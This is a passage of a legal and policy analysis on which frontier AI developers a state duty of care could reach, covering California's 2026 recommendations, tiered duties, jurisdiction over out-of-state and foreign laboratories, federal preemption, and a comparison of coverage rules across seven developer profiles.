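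Federal law can override state negligence law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules blocked a claim over a missing airbag, even though the federal statute had a savings clause, because the claim would have interfered with a deliberate federal plan to let manufacturers choose among safety devices. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Representative Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor. A floor normally leaves states free to require more, but it would help for Congress to state in the Act that its size tests do not reflect a decision to protect smaller developers from negligence claims.

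### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may soon add binding standards to this background duty. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until mid-November to recommend changes to its AI safety laws. The order asked about:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
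- independent checks of the safety documents that frontier companies file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models
- a broader definition of the safety incidents that companies must report

The agency's recommendations go further. They include baseline state standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor of California's November 18 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

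The announcement describes the baseline standards as binding "all AI developers" but does not define the phrase or set a threshold. Taken literally, the phrase covers small companies, hobbyists and even the bank with its letter-sorting model. More narrowly, it could mean every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The executive order supports the narrower reading because its requests all concern frontier models and their developers. The cost of independent testing at every stage also supports it, since requiring a hobbyist to pay for that would be absurd. But a legislature could apply the standards to all developers and require the testing only of larger companies.

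Reactions to the report show that it keeps a separate category for large frontier developers but would change who belongs to it. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, agreed in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. That would bring in a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed the report's call to fix the scope of existing state laws. The report would therefore set standards for "all" developers and add a tier with heavier duties that a company can enter through its spending. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers. That decision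 could matter more to a small developer than the standards themselves.

Under a baseline standard, unlike a duty of care, the state decides in advance what a developer must do. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety rule and so caused the kind of injury the rule was meant to prevent, to someone the rule was meant to protect. A victim could therefore use a breach of a baseline standard to support a negligence claim. Small developers would also benefit from knowing the minimum the law required of them. However, meeting the standards should not be a complete defence, because a developer might meet every one and still ignore an obvious danger that the state had not foreseen.

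The recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that an ordinary bill can take effect sooner only with an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote.

### Tiered duties

Tiers offer a middle course between a duty for a few firms and full regulation of everyone. California already has two but, as the state's non-partisan Legislative Analyst’s Office explains, both cover only companies that develop frontier systems. A duty of care could add a tier underneath:

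| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Anyone who trains, modifies or distils a model and knows, or should know, that it could materially help cause a catastrophe | Take reasonable care |
| Frontier | Developers above the compute threshold, and developers of smaller models that an agency has designated | Also take care over all their other models, keep compute records, publish release reports and report incidents |
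| Large frontier | Frontier developers with high revenue or heavy AI spending | Also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor |

The laboratory in the earlier comparison would be in the top tier. The small company would start in the basic tier, but an agency could move it up after learning what its biology model could do. The hobbyist would owe only reasonable care, and only if someone removing a model's refusals should have realised the danger. Obligations would still increase abruptly between tiers, but moving up a tier would add procedures to a duty the developer already owed.

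Penalties would need a basis other than training cost. SB 1047 set the maximum for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the training compute. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would be about $28 million for the laboratory and $140,000 for the small company. If the same rule applied to the hobbyist, who spent $500 on compute, the maximum would be $50. A statute could instead base the penalty on the danger the developer created and let the court reduce it for people who cannot pay. A court order before publication would do more good against a hobbyist than any fine, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

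## Reaching developers in other states and countries

A legislature can write a coverage clause that includes every frontier developer in the world, but it cannot make all of them comply. If a state sued a developer based elsewhere, the court would have to decide whether the statute applied to the developer's conduct, whether the court had jurisdiction over the developer, and whether the US Constitution allowed the state to regulate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so California can regulate much of their work without facing these obstacles. New York and Illinois face them more often, as does California when the developer is in Texas or China.

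### What the statutes say about territory

New York's law is the most explicit about territorial reach. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate). California's SB 53 has no specific language about activity within the state, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, and SB 1047 had none either. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 mentions location only in its filing rule, which bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois until it has filed a disclosure statement. SB 315's audit and reporting requirements have no territorial limit.

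Whether New York's clause applies depends on where the model is, regardless of who put it there. If a Texas company publishes a model's weights and a Manhattan hospital runs them, the model is operating in New York even if the company has never done business there. The clause also covers the model as a whole, so once a model operates partly in New York, the Act applies to risk assessments that the developer carries out in Austin.

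New York has a filing rule like Illinois's, which is narrower than the scope clause because it concerns what the developer itself does in the state. The penalty for ignoring it is small. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state office can charge a company with revenue above $500 million $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The Attorney General can seek larger penalties for missing documents, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she set up a team for this in November, before the January 1 filing deadline.

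When a state statute does not mention territory, courts presume that it regulates only conduct within the state. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), California's Supreme Court applied the state's overtime law to work that visiting employees did in California, but would not apply its unfair competition law to work they did in other states. Illinois's highest court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that the state's consumer fraud law covers a transaction only if the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A developer that trained and tested its model in Texas could quote that phrase in its defence.

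Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Only New York's text directly supports that reading, but courts would probably accept it for a developer that sells access in the state, because a safety law that exempted models trained elsewhere would give residents little protection. The presumption is a much stronger defence for a Texas developer that has withdrawn from California, at least for models it never offered there.

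Withdrawal is less effective under New York's wording. Suppose the Texas company blocks New York customers, but an Ohio firm builds a product on its model and sells it to New Yorkers. The model still operates partly in New York. A drafter could avoid this result by covering a developer only if it offers the model in the state or knows, or should know, that a distributor does. A developer that took reasonable steps to keep its model out would then escape the duty. A developer that had published a model's weights could not use this defence for that model, because it could no longer control where people run it.

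### Whether a court has power over the company

A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is headquartered or incorporated there. They can ordinarily hear a claim against an outside company only if the company deliberately dealt with the state and the claim is connected to those dealings.

In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a Californian could sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California. He had used his phone to buy clothes from a shop that processed payments through Shopify, and he alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on the phone and collected his data without permission. The court allowed the suit because Shopify knew the phone was in California, and it did not require him to show that Shopify treated Californians differently from other customers. The ruling rejected a version of an argument online businesses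 had made, that a website open to everyone is not aimed at any particular state.

A Texas developer that takes payment from Californians and runs their requests has contact with California, but whether it can be sued there is a harder question when someone else's use of the model causes the injury. Suppose a customer in Ohio uses the model to attack a California hospital. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford had first sold the cars involved in two accidents outside the states where they crashed. The US Supreme Court let the suits proceed in those states because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models there. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells its model in California could probably be sued there over the hospital attack, even though the attacker was in Ohio.

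If the developer had left California before releasing that model, the hospital would have more trouble suing it there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer seized two gamblers' cash at Atlanta's airport. The gamblers felt the loss in Nevada, where they lived, but the Supreme Court held that this did not give Nevada's courts power over the officer. A developer that never offered its new model in California could argue that the hospital's location is the claim's only connection to the state. It could still face claims in California about models it sold there before it left.

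A statute can reduce these disputes by making consent to jurisdiction a condition of doing business. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required companies registering in the state to let its courts hear any claim against them, though one of the five justices in the majority thought such a law might violate the commerce clause. A frontier law could set a narrower condition, requiring developers that offer covered models in the state to appoint a local agent to receive court papers and to accept jurisdiction over claims under that law. New York's Act requires a developer's disclosure statement to name three contacts for official inquiries, but it does not require the developer to consent to being sued there by New Yorkers or the state.

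### The commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause.

Older cases seemed to forbid any state law that controlled business elsewhere. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court stopped New York from barring milk that a dealer had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. A frontier developer could argue that a state duty of care has a similar effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes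 the argument that New York's standards effectively determine how a complying developer manages its model globally.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much weaker. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mainly affected farms elsewhere. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. They read the milk and beer cases as concerning laws that protected local businesses from competition, whereas California's rule applied equally to its own farmers.

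A duty of care that applied equally to developers in San Francisco and Austin would have the same advantage. Unlike a meat company, which can keep a separate supply for California, a developer can hardly train a second frontier model for one state. But it can offer a different version in that state, add safeguards for customers there, or sell nothing there. The pork farmers had also claimed that separating their supplies was impractical.

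Challengers could also rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The farmers still lost, because one of the five joined two others in holding that judges could not weigh financial costs against California's moral interest in animal welfare. Courts have long accepted the prevention of mass deaths as a reason to regulate, so a statutory duty of care would be easier to defend than the pork law, though a requirement that added cost without reducing risk would be vulnerable.

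The Constitution still limits a state's power to directly regulate transactions outside its borders. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices objected that an Illinois takeover law could govern share sales in which nobody from Illinois took part. A California law gave artists a share of the price when Californians resold their work, but the federal appeals court for the western states struck down the part that covered sales in other states (*Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's*, 2015).

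These cases suggest a different form for some of SB 1047's duties. The bill required precautions before training, whether or not the developer would offer the model in California. The pork law only set conditions for selling pork in California, so Iowa farmers who sold elsewhere did not have to meet them. A statute could similarly forbid anyone to offer a covered model in the state unless they had taken reasonable care in developing it. The Texas seller would then owe the duty because it chose to enter the California market, and a company that stayed out would not owe it.

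MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help the Act survive a commerce clause challenge. The clause excludes models with no connection to the state. But a model available online everywhere will almost always operate partly in New York, so the clause excludes few of the models that matter.

The state also has an interest in harm that crosses its border. If a company in Texas carelessly causes a chemical leak that injures people in New Mexico, a court can apply New Mexico's law to the injury. A frontier AI statute could therefore let residents claim damages from an outside developer whose carelessness foreseeably injured them in the state, provided a court had jurisdiction. The Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurs should extend only to companies that develop a model in the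 state or offer one there.

### A Chinese laboratory with no American office

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a dangerous model's weights but has no sales or staff in the United States. Its model may fall below the state laws' compute threshold, as Kimi K2.5 apparently does, but a duty of care with a lower threshold could apply. New York's scope clause would cover the model once somebody ran it in New York. A California court would first have to infer that a statute without a territorial clause applied to work done entirely in China.

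Jurisdiction would be harder to establish. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), California's Supreme Court held, four to three, that a Texas man connected with a website that had posted code for decrypting DVDs could not be sued in California. He knew that copying would hurt the state's film industry, but anyone could read the site and he had no business in the state. A laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download looks more like Pavlovich than like Shopify, which had put software on a phone it knew was in California. If the laboratory also sold access to Californians or licensed the model to a company there, the state would have a much stronger case for jurisdiction.

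A federal duty would make foreign developers easier to reach. If no state's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, a federal court can consider its contacts with the whole country, but only for claims under federal law. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less strictly than the states' power. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

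Even a valid judgment is useful only if the laboratory has assets the state can collect. A state could try to seize the laboratory's American bank accounts, its shares in American companies or money that American customers owe it. A laboratory that only gives its weights away may have none of these. Even if it belongs to a larger group with American assets, courts ordinarily treat the parent's property as separate. The state laws count affiliates' revenue together, but they do not make one affiliate pay another's penalties.

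Courts in most countries refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so China's courts are unlikely to enforce an American penalty. A victim with a damages award might have some chance, because in 2017 a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles court's judgment in a private dispute over the sale of company shares. Penalties can also be hard to enforce within the United States, where each state must generally honour the others' judgments but need not enforce their penalties. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), Nevada's highest court refused to enforce a California judgment that penalised a company for an illegal billboard. A Texas developer with no property in California might therefore resist a civil penalty more easily than an award of damages to victims.

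The state has more influence over American companies that host or modify the model than over the laboratory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so running the model takes at least 13 chips. Most Americans will therefore use such a model through a company that runs it for them. That company can test the model, identify its customers and stop offering it, and a statute could require reasonable care in each of these. A statute could also apply the duty to an American company that modifies the weights, using a test based on the effect of its changes.

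A website that only stores weights for download is a less suitable target. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided, and a host would argue that this covers weights. Removing the files from one site would also do little if copies remained on others. A duty to act on a specific official warning would be easier to defend than a duty to test every upload.

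*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, has useful wording for reaching people around the developer. An emergency order against a developer would also bind its affiliates, its successors and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would apply to models made by fine-tuning, pruning or merging the original, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. An American cloud company that partnered with the developer could be acting in concert with it. A stranger who had only downloaded the weights probably would not be, so a statute meant to stop that person as well would have to name independent hosts and modifiers.

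None of this would stop a criminal who downloads the weights from a Chinese site and owns enough chips. A state duty of care can reduce careless distribution within the country, but preventing the original release would require action by China or pressure from the federal government.

### The federal challenge to state laws

An executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Commerce Department was to identify problematic laws and could refer them to a Justice Department task force. The order names only Colorado's AI Act, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* includes SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws it could affect. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to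 Oversight* advises companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remain in force unless a court or a further federal measure changes that.

The task force got its chance on April 9, 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law compels speech, regulates out-of-state companies in breach of the commerce clause, is too vague and denies equal protection. Two weeks later, the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department based its own challenge on equal protection because the law treats some forms of discrimination differently from others, an issue that a frontier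 duty of care would not raise.

xAI had also sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, California's law on training data, and an appeal in that case was before the federal appeals court in the spring. Nobody appears to have brought a similar suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. That does not show that the laws are safe from challenge. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and the largest developers already do much of what all three require. A duty of care would cost them more and give them more reason to sue.

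Congress has much more power over state law than the President does, because a valid federal statute can override it. The 2026 drafts would use that power in different ways.

| Federal text | Effect on state law | Likely effect on a state duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June | Blocks state laws on model development for three years, but not those on use or deployment | Blocks duties during training; duties at release are open to dispute |
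| FRONTIER Act, July | Blocks new state obligations on frontier transparency, audits, independent verification and incident reporting | Uncertain, because the list does not mention a duty of care |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Overrides state AI laws and creates a federal duty of care | Probably replaces the state duty |

The June draft's distinction, which Roll Call reported, would be hard to apply to a duty of care. Deciding whether to release a model is part of deploying it, but any carelessness in that decision may have begun during training. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended a similar bill that would override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

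The FRONTIER Act is the most important of these texts for a state drafter because one clause lists what states could not do. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and that it preserves generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive. A statute that imposed a duty of care only on frontier developers would not be generally applicable, but it would not regulate disclosure or audits either. A developer could still argue that the state duty interfered with the federal scheme. This argument would be especially relevant to the largest companies, because a federally licensed body would assess their precautions. The federal floor in Trahan's updated version should leave states more room.

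The Senate talks have produced less. Stan reported in September that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models, though companies could contest its decisions in federal court. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told them that the committee could not consider a bill until after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

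Democrats then won both houses and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress seem inclined toward heavier regulation, but that the President, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The most likely compromise would combine the uniform national rules the President wants with the stronger developer duties Democrats want, but deadlock is just as likely. For now, no federal frontier AI statute prevents a state from imposing a duty of care, though one could override the state's law within a year or two.

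### Whether a few states should set the rules

About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' similar laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states and everywhere else. Texans share the burden through higher prices or delayed products, but cannot vote for the legislators responsible. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

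The objection that state laws would create a patchwork is strongest against detailed rules. If one state required a test that another prohibited, a developer could not obey both. A duty of reasonable care seldom creates such conflicts, and companies already face the negligence law of 50 states. Juries might still disagree about the same release, and the strictest state would then influence what everyone else could use. National security is also a federal responsibility, and a state office may lack access to the classified information needed to judge some weapons risks.

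States reply that they are protecting their own residents and that Congress has had years to act. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes this argument in support of a new research centre at Binghamton University: "While the federal government fails to act, New York is leading the way". An epidemic or a cyberattack would injure people in New York wherever the developer had trained the model. One answer to the Texans' complaint about representation is that they elect members of Congress, who can replace a state's rule with a national one. CSIS adds that state experiments could give Congress a blueprint for a national rule.

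The states have the better argument as long as Congress has not legislated on the subject, provided they regulate companies that choose to enter their markets or that injure their residents. Their argument weakens if Congress passes a law that protects people about as well, because a second duty would then add cost with little extra safety. Existing state laws already allow for this in part. New York's office can accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports, and Illinois can treat compliance with a designated federal standard as compliance with its Act, if that standard also requires independent audits. A state duty of care could include a similar clause, giving way only to an enforceable federal duty that covers the same developers.

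## Comparing the clauses on seven kinds of developer

A drafter can find gaps in a coverage clause by applying it to particular companies. The comparison below uses five clauses: SB 1047, the original RAISE Act, the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share, the EU's rules, and a company trigger based on research spending. The trigger uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative figure of $1 billion a year on broadly capable models. The state bill closest to this trigger is Michigan's House Bill 4668, which, according to CSIS, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million of compute on a model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months.

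### The seven developers

OpenAI is the example of a leading laboratory. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 10^27 operations, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 above $20 billion.

Compute estimates for other leading laboratories are incomplete. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Coverage under the state laws depends on the compute a developer used, whether or not outsiders have estimated it, so these figures are not enough to support CSIS's inference that the laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

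Researchers know more about companies' total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a company with 1% of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Capacity figures can therefore show which companies could train a frontier model, but not whether they have trained one.

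IBM represents large companies with modest models. Its annual report for 2024 gives revenue of $62.8 billion. In October of that year it released Granite 3.0, whose largest dense version has about 8 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations

The other profiles use Safe Superintelligence, Kimi K2.5, Composer 2.5 and two hypothetical companies as examples. Costs are based on an assumed price of $2 an hour for H100 chips.

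| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory (OpenAI) | Nearly 10^27 | About $1.4 billion | Over $20 billion, annualised |
| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | 3.6 × 10^26 | $500 million | At most $120 million |
| Foreign laboratory releasing open weights (Kimi K2.5) | 6 × 10^24 | About $8 million | Not known |
| Large company with a modest model (IBM) | 5.8 × 10^23 | About $800,000 | $62.8 billion |
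| Company training heavily on open weights (Cursor) | 4 × 10^25, of which 3.4 × 10^25 its own | $47 million for its own share | Over $1 billion, annualised |
| Distiller of a closed frontier model | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | $20 million |
| Start-up fine-tuning an open model of 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^22 added | $50,000 | Under $1 million |

Suppose also that the well-funded laboratory spends $1.2 billion a year on research in total, including the $500 million training run.

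### The results

"Covered" means the developer would have to assess or reduce the risk of catastrophe. Under the current state laws, only large frontier developers have such duties, and in the EU only providers of models with systemic risk do. A developer marked "Not covered" may still have to file reports or keep documents. The table does not account for whether a court would have jurisdiction.

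| Developer | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | California, New York and Illinois now | EU rules | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Foreign laboratory releasing open weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
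| Large company with a modest model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Company training heavily on open weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Distiller | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Start-up with a cheap fine-tune | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

The three American compute clauses differ only in whether they cover the laboratory with little revenue. Legislators argued for two years over cost floors, distillation and revenue, but all three clauses start from a threshold of 10^26 operations, and four of the seven developers are far below it. The start-up began with a model above the threshold but added very little compute of its own.

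### Where the clauses disagree

**The laboratory with little revenue.** SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act cover this laboratory because their tests depend on what it spent on training. Both also cover models that the laboratory does not release. SB 1047 required the developer to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The original RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as supplying it to others.

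The current laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are narrower on both points. Their revenue test removes the laboratory from the upper tier, and they now define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers the laboratory, because the laboratory has nothing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a provider must notify the Commission once it expects a model to pass 10^25 operations. A laboratory that never plans to sell anything could argue that it is not a provider.

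The spending trigger covers the laboratory, which spends $200 million more than the threshold. It would not cover a laboratory that trained the same model on a total budget of $900 million, though Michigan's $100 million test would cover both.

The clauses also treat the sale of a model differently. Under the original RAISE Act, a buyer that acquired all the rights became the model's large developer. SB 1047 and the current state laws define a developer as whoever trained the model, so a buyer that only used it would owe no duty. A drafter should restore the transfer rule, because without it a laboratory could sell its model and close down, leaving nobody with a duty over it.

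**The foreign laboratory and the large company.** Only the spending trigger leaves doubt about these two. IBM spent about $7.5 billion on research and development in 2024, but that includes work on mainframes, ordinary software and quantum computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only research on broadly capable models, which IBM's accounts do not list separately. If such research accounted for more than about 13% of the budget, the trigger would cover IBM even though training the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite used less than $1 million of compute.

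Covering IBM by mistake would matter mainly if the same trigger also required audits, since reasonable care over a modest model requires little effort. The foreign laboratory is harder to classify because a private company abroad may not publish accounts, and a state would struggle to make it produce them.

The foreign laboratory's other four results depend on the compute it used itself. If it also trained Kimi K2.5 on the outputs of a closed American model, as US agencies allege of Moonshot's models generally, a drafter should check the distiller's results too. The four results don't mean that the laboratory's models are safe, and the hacking scores of Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest they may not be.

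**The company training on open weights.** Cursor is covered only in the EU, because its own training used far more than a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 and the combined total passes 10^25 operations. Cursor's best argument against coverage would be that Composer 2.5 is too specialised to count as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, and they count computer code as text. They exempt models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, but a coding agent that follows instructions in plain English and uses many tools has a much weaker claim to that exemption.

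Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine advise that, in New York, companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Cursor did more, training the model with several times the compute used for the original. The state laws still do not cover it because the total compute is below 10^26.

Cursor's research spending is uncertain. The compute for Composer 2.5 cost about $47 million on these assumptions, far below $1 billion. But compute for the larger model Cursor is training with SpaceXAI would cost about $560 million at the same prices, and the statute would need a rule for dividing shared costs.

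**The distiller.** The EU rules add the compute used to train the teacher model to the distiller's own 5.8 × 10^24 operations. They cover the distiller if training the teacher took more than about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, because the total then passes 10^25. The distiller may not know how much compute the teacher took, so it could be covered without being able to work out why.

Under the original RAISE Act, the distilled model would have been a frontier model, but its developer would have fallen $92 million short of the spending threshold for a large developer, so nobody would have had duties under the Act for that model.

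CSIS thinks legislators probably removed the distillation clause because they realised that developers might build small, powerful models using other techniques, which the clause would not cover. The evidence that this was their reason is weak, but the objection is sound.

**The cheap fine-tune.** The start-up's status in the EU depends on how strictly the one-third rule applies. The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. On that reading the start-up would not become a provider, since a third of 1.5 × 10^26 is 5 × 10^25, more than a thousand times what it used. But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the third as only an indication of a significant change. If the start-up's $50,000 fine-tune removed the model's refusals, the Commission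 could argue that it had significantly changed the systemic risk.

The start-up's low revenue keeps it out of the upper tier in all three states, no matter how a court counts the inherited compute. It might still be an ordinary frontier developer in Illinois, and so have to publish reports and report incidents, because the Illinois wording omits California's condition that the developer itself used the computing power.

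The table shows which developers have duties, but a drafter should also check whether anybody has a duty over each model. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for the cheap fine-tune on its sponsors' reading, but probably not on a literal one. Neither Moonshot nor Cursor would have a duty over Composer 2.5 under the American compute clauses. Leaving out a small modifier is defensible if someone else has a duty over the modified model, but much less so if nobody does.

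The one-third rule in the EU column comes from European Commission guidelines. The Commission states that these guidelines concern only the AI Act and not other EU laws, including those on liability. An American legislature that copied the rule into a duty of care would be using it to decide who pays for harm, which the Commission did not design it to do.

### The same test with more efficient training

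The next table repeats the comparison for OpenAI and Cursor, assuming each could train an equally capable model with a third or a tenth of the compute. For Cursor, only its own share of the compute shrinks, because Kimi K2.5 has already been trained. The three American compute clauses share a column because they give the same results.

| Developer | Efficiency | Compute needed | American compute clauses | EU rules | Research spending above $1 billion |
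|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Today | Nearly 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading laboratory | 3 times | Nearly 3.3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading laboratory | 10 times | Just under 10^26 | **Not covered** | Covered | Covered |
| Company training on open weights | Today | 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Company training on open weights | 3 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
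| Company training on open weights | 10 times | 9.4 × 10^24 | Not covered | **Not covered** | Unclear |

A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would still fall under all three American clauses if it took a third as much compute to train, but under none of them if it took a tenth as much. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, a tenfold reduction would take between one and just over two years. That would only narrowly remove the model from the clauses, and the starting compute figure is an outside estimate, so the reduction needed might be a factor of 11 or 12.

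OpenAI would probably use better methods to train a stronger model, and it would remain a frontier developer because of the models it has already trained. The result matters more for companies that catch up later and for a laboratory's own efficient models, such as most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

Cursor would still count as a provider in the EU after a tenfold improvement, because its 3.4 × 10^24 operations would be 57% of Kimi K2.5's. The two together would total just under 10^25 operations, so Cursor would have documentation duties, but its model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

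Changing the threshold would alter some of these results. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, as some of its advisers have recommended, Cursor would lose its systemic-risk duties today. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year. If the states lowered theirs to 10^25 for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, OpenAI's model would stay covered after a tenfold improvement, and Cursor would come under the state laws once its revenue for a full calendar year passed $500 million.

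An earlier version of SB 53 might have let California's Attorney General make such a change by regulation. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, legislators removed that power and replaced it with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

### Questions to ask of a draft

1. Does a model as capable as today's best stay covered if it takes a tenth of the compute to train? (Leading laboratory, current state laws, in the second table)
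2. Does the duty depend on what a company earns, even if it has billions to spend? (Laboratory with little revenue, current state laws)
3. Does the duty apply to a model that the company uses only internally? (Laboratory with little revenue, EU rules)
4. If the developer sells the model, does the buyer take on the duty? (Laboratory with little revenue, SB 1047)
5. If the developer is out of reach, does anyone who hosts or modifies its model in the state owe a duty? (Foreign laboratory, SB 1047)
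6. Can an official check the figure that decides coverage without relying on the company's own definition of AI research? (Large company, research spending)
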